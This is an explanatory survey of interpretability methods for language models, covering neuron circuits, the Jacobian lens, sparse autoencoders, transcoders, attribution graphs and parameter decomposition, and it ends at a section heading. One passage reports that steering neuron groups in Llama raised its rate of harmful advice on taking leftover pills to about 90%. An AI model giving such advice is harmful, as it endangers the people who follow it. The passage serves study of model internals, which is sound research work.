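Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 such questions to find out whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, has separate neurons for the intermediate steps.

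They had no altered prompts here, so they used zero as the baseline. They measured the output as the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of it. A sum of logits doesn't change sign with the answer, so constant contributions don't cancel. Twelve neurons appeared in every dataset at many token positions, and the team removed them by hand because they seemed to be active all the time.

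This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers picked out 23 that had particularly meaningful automated descriptions of when they fire, and sorted them into six groups. "Capital" and "state" have six neurons each, "say a capital" has four, "say Austin" has three, and "Dallas" and "Texas" have two each. The same categories had appeared in circuits made of transcoder features in a different model. Some of the labels are imprecise. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

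The team then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggests. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

This is good evidence that the five groups can influence the steps they seem to represent, but weaker evidence that they are *the* mechanism, because the team chose the neurons by their descriptions and selected one multiplier for each group. A multiplier of −4 can also push neurons far outside their normal range. The experiment provides no evidence about the other 234 neurons, which make up 91% of the circuit.

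The researchers tested neuron 8079 in layer 23 on the whole dataset. It had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2. For most questions, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model evidently still identified the state but not its capital. This is much stronger evidence than the result for Dallas alone, because the neuron has the same role across many questions.

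### Grouping neurons automatically

A researcher can select 23 neurons by hand, but this is impractical for larger circuits, and two researchers might select different neurons. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automates both the grouping and the labelling. For each neuron, it records how much every input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the five highest logits. The paper calls these two lists the neuron's attribution profile.

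A profile covers influences that a list of top examples can miss. The team sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. A neuron can also affect predictions several tokens later. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was active at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

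ADAG groups neurons that have both similar inputs and similar outputs. It measures each similarity on a scale where 1 means identical profiles and negative values mean opposing ones. It then sets negative values to zero and combines the input similarity a and the output similarity b into a single score, 2ab/(a + b). Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If one neuron promotes the words that the other suppresses, the pair scores zero. ADAG averages each pair's scores over the prompts where both neurons appear, and a standard clustering algorithm uses these averages to divide the neurons into groups.

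A person still has to choose the number of groups. With 64 groups for the capitals questions, almost no group mixed neurons with opposite effects, but the groups were not clearly separated, scoring 0.19 on a separation measure that runs from −1 to 1. The boundaries are therefore partly arbitrary, and another reasonable setting could move neurons from one group to another.

To label the groups, one language model writes descriptions of each profile and another tries to predict the profile from the description. The team compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight manually assembled groups for the Dallas question. The average correlation between predicted and actual input profiles was 0.77 for the model's descriptions and 0.78 for the expert's. For output profiles, it was 0.81 for the model's and 0.65 for the expert's. The model had an advantage because the team kept the best of its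 20 attempts for each group.

Setting some of the automatic groups to zero changed the model's answers in ways that fit the groups' labels. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", it answered "Texas" (93.4%). Without the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Most of the other groups had little effect when removed one at a time, possibly because the remaining groups compensated.

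Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that can lead the model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. The unmodified model gave harmful advice in 28% of 50 answers. Setting a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised this to 88%, although 21% of the answers were then incoherent. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%.

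Other labels were misleading. Removing a group labelled "medication safety deflection" would be expected to make harmful advice more common, but it eliminated the harmful advice. A label can summarise a neuron group's attribution profile well and still give a wrong idea of what removing the group does, so the steering test is essential.

### Averaging a whole layer's influence

Gradients can also measure the influence of directions in the residual stream, which need not line up with any neuron. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), a paper from Anthropic's interpretability team, introduces the Jacobian lens. It finds the directions in each layer that make the model more likely to say a given word, now or later in the text.

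Let h(t) be the residual stream at the chosen layer and token t, and let h_final(t′) be the final vector at the same token or a later one. The Jacobian ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t) is a table of slopes that gives the effect of every coordinate of h(t) on every coordinate of h_final(t′). The lens averages these tables:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t),

over all tokens t, all t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J by the model's final matrix gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. To read an activation, researchers apply J, the model's usual normalisation and the final matrix, and look at the words with the highest scores.

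In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the sentence, the Jacobian lens's top words included "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither. A simpler method, the logit lens, applies the model's final matrix directly to a middle layer's activations, as if the layers in between did nothing. Swapping two concepts along the Jacobian lens's directions changed the model's answer substantially more often than using the logit lens's directions.

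In a single prompt, a direction might affect the output only because the prompt uses the concept in an unusual way. The method therefore averages the slopes over many prompts, which keeps the direction's general tendency to make the model say a word and removes much of what is specific to one context. However, the method can miss a direction that raises a word's score in some contexts and lowers it in others, because the positive and negative slopes cancel.

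The Anthropic team also tested how much of a concept's representation these directions account for. They took the model's average activation when someone asks about a concept, subtracted its average for other concepts, and approximated the difference with a positive combination of 16 lens directions. The approximation typically held only 6–7% of the variance. When the team used it to swap one concept for another, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Using the remainder, which held about 93% of the variance, had the same effect in only 5% of trials, even though the team rescaled both parts to the same size. As with the principal components of GPT-2, variance was a poor guide to influence, at least on what the model reported.

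There are more of these directions than the residual stream has dimensions, and together they can produce any activation, so they don't form a subspace in the usual sense. The researchers single out the activations that a few of the directions, usually no more than 25, can approximate well.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens mostly produced words that made no sense. The Anthropic team could not tell whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) tested the second possibility by using RelP's rules for normalisation, SiLU and gated products in the backward pass. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" then appeared in the readout for the word "sushi" at layer 2 instead of layer 14. In most of the models tested, removing the new lens's directions also reduced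 accuracy more than removing the original lens's directions. So at least some of the noise came from errors that accumulate over many layers of backpropagation. The readouts did not improve in the smallest models.

The Jacobian lens is also noisy because it gives every token position equal weight. If nine positions have a slope of 1 and the tenth has a slope of −50, the average is −4.1, which has the wrong sign for nine of the ten. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address this with the J++ lens, which sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the results using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses RelP's rules and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than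 either earlier lens.

It is unclear how well these methods work on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 with both 30 and 150 text sequences. Too little text probably doesn't explain this, since ten prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the logit lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Because the formula averages over all later tokens, it also can't distinguish a direction that affects the next word from one that matters fifty words later. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, measured the effects separately by distance in several open models. At most a quarter of a small change's immediate effect reached the next token, and in the deepest layers 3–6% did. An AI system ran most of these experiments with little supervision, so the exact figures need checking.

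The J++ lens has the same limitation. It computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster but merges them into one linear map per layer, so a direction still has the same estimated effect in every context.

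## Learned dictionaries of features

The Jacobian lens finds one direction per token in the vocabulary, so it can miss features that no single token describes. Principal components don't depend on the vocabulary, but a layer with n neurons has at most n of them, which is too few if the layer stores more than n features in superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids both limits. It learns its directions from the activations, and its list of directions, called a dictionary, can be as long as the researcher chooses.

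For an activation vector x, the SAE's encoder computes a strength for each of the m directions in the dictionary, where m is usually many times the number of dimensions:

z = ReLU(Ux + b).

The decoder then approximates x by adding up the directions at those strengths:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c.

Training adjusts the matrix U, the directions dᵢ and the constants b and c to minimise the average of

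‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the strengths of the active directions, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to use fewer directions. Each direction has length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. Researchers call the dictionary entries "features", although they disagree about how well these match the features that the model uses.

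The encoder can remove interference between overlapping directions. With five directions spaced evenly around a circle, a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. If the encoder multiplies every reading by 1.45, subtracts 0.45 and applies a ReLU, it outputs about 1 for the active feature and 0 for the other four.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. When x is exactly d₁, the z that minimises (1 − z)² + λz is z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the SAE gives a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews several designs that avoid this. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest strengths, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and penalise the number of active features, whatever their strength.

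Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic brought the method to wide attention in 2023 with *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied a small transformer. A year later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues trained a dictionary of 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were in use. Neither number measures how many features the model has, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary.

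### Replacing the MLP layers

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the next layer transforms them. A feature's effect on a later feature passes through the nonlinear step of an MLP block, so it depends on everything else active at the time. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the block's output from its input, using an encoder and a decoder like an SAE's.

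Suppose an earlier feature s has strength aₛ and direction dₛ, and a later feature t has encoder vector eₜ. The direct contribution of s to the input of t is then

aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ).

Only the first factor changes with the prompt. The second, called the virtual weight, is the same everywhere.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One such feature can replace a chain of near-identical features in successive layers. For an 18-layer research model, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features had about 88 active per token. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when using separate transcoders for each layer with the same total size.

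They then replaced all the MLP blocks in the research model. The modified model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The team had picked prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy words don't inflate this figure.

### Tracing one answer

A substitute that disagrees with the original model half the time can't explain any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and fix the substitute's attention patterns and normalisation divisors at the values from that run. They also measure the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's approximation of it, and add that difference back as an "error node". The corrected substitute matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because the error nodes supply what the transcoder misses.

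With those constants in place, each feature's input is a plain sum. Every term in the sum becomes an arrow in an attribution graph, which connects tokens, active features and error nodes to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. To calculate influence, they ignore the arrows' signs and scale the arrows entering each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply these shares along each path to the output and add up the results. If the answer gets 75% of its input from feature X and 25% from feature Y, and Y gets half of its own input from X, then X has an influence of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. Keeping the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence typically leaves a tenth of the nodes.

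Ameisen and colleagues tested this score by ablating every feature on 20 prompts and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Influence over all paths predicted the change best, followed by direct arrows to the output, then activation strength.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million features. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". They grouped the features in the graph by hand and found that "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both activate "say Austin" features, which the "Dallas" features also activate directly.

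The researchers tested this account on the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and inhibiting "capital" did the reverse. When they inhibited the "Texas" group and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so this is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

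Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, and the cases they published are successes. One common reason for failure is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. When a multiple-choice question asks in what year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter beside 1945, but it doesn't show how the model picked that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention patterns. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, several groups have also rebuilt the method for open models.

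### From the substitute back to the original

An attribution graph describes the repaired substitute model, which may compute the same answer differently from the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder moved the "Copenhagen" features into the first layer, so its graph had no such loop. If the original model has the loop, the simpler graph misdescribes the mechanism, even though the substitute gives the right answer.

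Interventions on the original model can expose such errors, but some interventions are almost certain to succeed. If attention is held constant and feature B reads from feature A, simple arithmetic determines how much changing A alters B's input. The informative test is whether the resulting change in B affects later features and the answer, as it did when "California" replaced "Texas". Even then, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal strength, and they typically chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Both choices make success more likely.

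Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two models more broadly by making the same change in each. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew over further layers, and the effects differed even more in size than in direction. A graph is therefore more reliable for effects between nearby layers than for long chains of effects.

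Researchers can also test the method on a task whose mechanism they already partly know. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons in GPT-2 Small that complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" by raising the scores of later years and lowering those of earlier ones. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model. They selected influential features from the graph for that one prompt, then measured each feature's effect on every possible ending for about 100 starting years.

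The match was partial. Many features promoted large numbers, as expected, but the one that most influenced the ending "18" mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote "62" even when the war began in 1790. Another feature had an effect only when the starting year was 1711, so it worked more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones and also fired in phrases such as "pros and cons".

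Goodfire suggests that choosing features from several prompts might give a cleaner result. The researchers compared output scores and top examples but did not switch the features off. The replication therefore shows that the method finds relevant features, but it does not show whether GPT-2 uses them as the graph implies.

### Two features that fire on "green"

Feature labels usually come from top examples and from the words a feature promotes directly. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic show that these can fail to predict how a feature affects the model's output. They asked a model what colour grass is. Two features with similar top examples fired on the same token, and both promoted words related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

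They differ because they connect to different features. Feature B feeds features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". Feature A feeds features for writing the six-character hexadecimal colour codes used on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

Virtual weights alone are a poor way to find these connections, because two features can have a large virtual weight between them and never fire on the same text. The researchers therefore used a weighting that Ameisen and colleagues had introduced. For a virtual weight V between source s and target t, it is

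V × average(aₛaₜ) / average(aₜ),

where both averages run over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average strength, counting each token in proportion to how strongly the target fires there. If the source has strength 2 on half of the target's activity and is silent on the rest, the fraction is 1 and the connection keeps its weight. If the two never fire together, the weight becomes zero.

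This correction has flaws. A tiny virtual weight can rank highly if the two features often fire together. A source feature that always suppresses its target gets a corrected weight of zero, even though it may matter a great deal.

To test whether connections help in general, the team collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. The team asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first and 1 if it always comes last, so random ranking averages 0.5.

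| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top examples and connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Picking the right feature based on what makes it fire worked barely better than guessing. Using connections helped, but the right feature in a group of five still ranked between second and third on average, with a score of 0.355. The sample was also small, at ten groups, and the team chose features that were hard to tell apart.

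### What the dictionary leaves out

The most direct objection to learned dictionaries is that they lose information the model needs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a result in which GPT-4, with a 16-million-feature SAE inserted, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Larger dictionaries reduce the error but may not eliminate it. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a curve fitted to the errors of dictionaries of different sizes levels off at about 19% of the variance, although this is an extrapolation.

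Explanations built from learned features are also affected by the error term, the part of the activations that the features don't reconstruct. The SAE features that explained most of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70m worked alongside an error term, and Shi and colleagues report that removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The smaller circuits that people interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. In Ameisen and colleagues' research model, 39% of the influence in the average graph ran through error nodes. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused.

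Image models show a similar loss. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks in an image generator with transcoders, and the generated pictures kept their composition but lost fine detail. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing only the late layers of an image classifier did little harm, but replacing all the layers did more.

One reply is that error nodes at least make the gap visible on each prompt. Another is to change what the SAE is trained to preserve. Training on squared error favors high-variance directions, as PCA does. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary SAE used 593 features around one high-variance direction, although overwriting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the model's predictions and later activations used only two features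 there. Such training can more than halve the increase in the model's loss caused by the SAE, with the same number of active features. However, SAEs trained to preserve only the predictions learn different features in different training runs and route the computation differently.

### Features that split and features with holes

A dictionary can also reconstruct activations perfectly and still split them into the wrong features. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "animal" and "dog", and both are active at strength 1 whenever the text mentions a dog. An SAE with one feature for each direction incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ on dogs. If it instead learns a "dog" feature that points halfway between the two directions, it can represent dogs with that feature alone, at strength 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The "animal" feature then fires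 on every animal except dogs, an effect called absorption.

Absorption also happens in dictionaries trained on real language models. In one for Gemma 2 2B, a feature for words that begin with S did not activate on "short", and a feature specific to that word represented its first letter instead. Ablating the feature for "short" lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6 points. No other feature had an effect above 0.5 points.

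Feature splitting is a related problem, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. The same step in a behaviour can therefore appear under different features on different prompts, so an average over a dataset may underrate the importance of each one.

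Some feature splitting could reflect real distinctions in the model, but the training objective can also produce it where no such distinctions exist. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data with only two true features, on which a random dictionary of 1,000 directions scored better than the best dictionary of two directions.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own, so that general features can't rely on later, narrower ones. On the first-letter task, this cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by two percentage points. However, the researcher assumes the nested structure, and it brought no advantage on models of board games, where the true features were known.

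### Practical tasks and random baselines

In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs performed poorly on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing SAE features in probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. Probes that used the raw activations did better on average, including when training examples were scarce or mislabelled, although SAE features did better on some datasets. In another 2025 comparison, which Shi and colleagues also review, SAEs were less effective than prompting or simpler directions at steering a model.

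These results are a good reason not to use an SAE to detect a concept that researchers can already name and have examples of. They are weaker evidence about mechanisms, because the best detector of a concept need not use the same directions as the model. An SAE can also suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. But this benefit has to justify the computation needed to train it, especially since Arora and colleagues found equally small circuits made of neurons, which require no second network. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 chip.

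*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case against trusting the features that SAEs learn. It tests SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Real models may not pack 32 features into each dimension, so the percentages may not carry over, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features.

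On real language models, SAEs with some parts restricted to random starting values scored 0.87 on how well written descriptions predict when a feature fires, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing one fact without disturbing others.

The closest matches mostly came from the mildest restriction, which let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random start fell to 0.8. That leaves a lot of room to learn, because a direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature it was originally at right angles to. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to around 0.6. They present their result as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) supports that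 reading. In its audit of a popular benchmark, a dictionary of true features with exactly correct strengths ranked below 11 of 35 learned dictionaries on one measure.

Better tests can distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features with concepts that people had marked in photographs. Scores for how well the features matched these concepts fell sharply when untrained SAEs or random activations replaced the trained SAEs. This is the most direct answer to the random baselines, but it concerns an image model, and the scores measure matches to human concepts, which may not be the ones the model uses.

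The best recent argument for SAEs as a tool for exploration comes from Anthropic, which uses them to investigate worrying behaviour in its models. In *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged a model's activations over each whole message before training the SAE, which gives one short list of features per message instead of one per token. In one message, the model wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

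Another language model judged that the new features described a message more completely 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out a message from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95%. This comparison is between SAEs, so it can't show that a dictionary beats simpler methods. Also, a feature that describes a wrong answer well may not have caused it.

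## Splitting the weights into parts

A sparse autoencoder learns features from a network's activations, which change with every input, so the features depend on its training text. If researchers could instead split the network's weights into parts and work out what each part does, their explanation might hold for every input, including kinds missing from the dataset, because the weights stay fixed.

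Splitting the weights also keeps the explanation within the original network, because the parts run in its architecture, with its nonlinear steps. A transcoder, by contrast, may reach the same output in a different way. Neurons are one way to divide the weights, but many are polysemantic, so parameter decomposition tries to learn better parts.

### Rank-one pieces

A weight matrix W turns an incoming vector x into an outgoing vector Wx. Parameter decomposition writes W as a sum of very simple matrices, each built from two vectors:

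W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Each piece c is a rank-one matrix. It computes the dot product v_c · x and outputs u_c multiplied by the result, so it reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. If the input x has no component along v_c, the piece outputs zero.

For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) turns three input numbers into two. If each input stands for a feature and only one feature is active at a time, we can give each feature its own piece of the matrix.

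| Piece | Reads | Writes | Output on (1, 0, 0) | Output on (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First feature | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | Second feature | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | Third feature | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Sum | | | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

When only the first feature is active, we can remove piece 2, piece 3 or both without changing the output. We could instead split the matrix by rows, with one piece for each output number. That would take only two pieces, but the third feature would need both. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, would also give only two pieces. Like principal component analysis, it can't produce more directions than there are dimensions.

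A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the method needs criteria for choosing one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, require the pieces to add up to the original weights and each piece to be simple. They also want as few pieces as possible to be necessary on any one input, and removing the unnecessary ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. A piece can be unnecessary because it reads a direction absent from the input or because it feeds a neuron that is switched off.

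### From toy networks to language models

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It splits the weights into parameter components, each of which can span the whole network. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It keeps the components with the highest scores and trains them to reproduce the output without the rest. It also penalizes each component's rank to encourage simpler components.

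The team tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they largely knew. In the toy model of superposition that stores five features in two dimensions, the method found one component per feature. The components had an average cosine similarity to the true directions of 0.998 but were about 11% too small. In another network, 50 neurons approximated 100 functions, so each neuron had to contribute to several. The method found a component for each function, but some components also carried part of a second one. This happened more often when the team divided the neurons between two layers.

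The method was impractical for real models. Each component took up as much memory as the network itself, and the settings often needed extensive tuning to get the right answer. The gradient scores could also be wrong.

Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, uses rank-one pieces, which need much less memory, and tests them by removing them. A second network reads the model's activations and predicts each piece's causal importance g at each token, from 0 for a removable piece to 1 for a necessary one. The method then multiplies each piece by

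m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while a piece with g = 0 can end up at any strength from zero to full. Training adjusts the pieces and the second network together, so that the output survives these random removals while the importances stay as low as possible. Researchers applied this method to a single layer of GPT-2 Small, but not to a whole language model.

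Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search for the most damaging values of r. It also penalises pieces that are important very often, to discourage one piece from serving two unrelated purposes.

### Removing the worst combination

Suppose the importance network marks 100 pieces as unnecessary, although 50 of them each add 0.1 to the output and the other 50 each subtract 0.1. Removing them all leaves the output unchanged, and setting each one to a random strength typically moves it by about 0.3. But an adversary can move the output by 5 by keeping the positive pieces and removing the negative ones, a combination that random strengths would almost never produce.

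This stricter test matters for combining explanations. A decomposition could have a separate component for every text in the dataset, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. Keeping only the matching component for each text would reproduce the outputs perfectly, but the decomposition would be a lookup table with no information about how the model works. It would fail the stricter test because the other components left switched on would interfere with the output.

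This can't happen if a decomposition passes the stricter test. Let S₁ be the pieces necessary for input x₁ and S₂ those necessary for x₂. Keeping both sets must give the right output on x₁, because x₁ doesn't need the additional pieces from S₂, and the same holds for x₂. Researchers could then merge explanations of single inputs into an explanation of a whole behaviour, such as closing brackets, and eventually of the whole model.

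But it may be unreasonable to expect a perfect score. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits add a little noise to the output, and this noise mostly cancels. An adversary with complete freedom could keep only the noise that points one way, as in the example with 100 pieces, making every circuit look necessary. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary apply the same removals to every text in a batch, so that it has to find flaws that affect many texts. They don't know how robust a decomposition needs to be.

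### About 10,000 pieces

They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. The method started with 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these remaining pieces, or about 2%, to process a token.

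The table below gives the model's loss when it runs on the pieces. The last column gives the share of the original model's training needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

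The 205 pieces therefore preserve much of what the model does but lose most of what it learned late in training. The last figure is close to the 10% for the sparse autoencoder in GPT-4, although that experiment used a far larger model and replaced the activations of only one layer.

Removing supposedly unnecessary pieces does far more damage when an adversary searches longer for harmful combinations to remove. The damage is measured by the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160, and 40 after 320. A model that gave every word in the vocabulary the same probability would score no more than about 11. Removing some combinations of these pieces therefore leaves the model worse than guessing, so the guarantee that explanations can be combined doesn't yet hold in full.

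Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP blocks. VPD increased the loss less for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. However, they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to imitate individual layers, which is the usual practice. When they trained both on the final output, VPD no longer did better. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

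These better transcoders worked only on the kind of input they had trained on, the original model's activations. When they instead received activations that included the errors of earlier transcoders, they raised the loss by about 3. VPD raised it by between 0.32 and 0.42 in both cases. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of learning what each block does. This is a good argument for staying within the original weights, even though doing so reduces accuracy somewhat.

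### Attention spread over several heads

Parameter decomposition treats attention matrices like any others, so a piece can extend over several heads. In each head, the current token produces a query vector and every earlier token produces a key vector. The dot product of the two determines how much attention the earlier token receives. If we split the query and key matrices into pieces, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of pieces. Leaving aside an adjustment for distance, query piece c and key piece d contribute

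(v_c · x) × (u_c · u_d) × (v_d · y),

where x is the vector at the current token and y the vector at the earlier one. The middle factor depends only on the weights, though it differs between heads. The other two say how strongly the two tokens activate the pieces.

In the model's second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and researchers would normally label it a previous-token head without analysing it further. Using VPD, the team found one query piece and one key piece, both important on more than 96% of tokens, whose interaction favours recent tokens in several heads. Removing this query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect. Analysing one head at a time would have missed most of this mechanism.

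Another query piece activates strongly on verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually counts as important only when the verb follows a word such as "it" or "there". In "she was", the verb activates the piece, but no earlier word activates a matching key piece, so the query has little effect. The mechanism is imprecise, since the verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

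### The princess lost her crown

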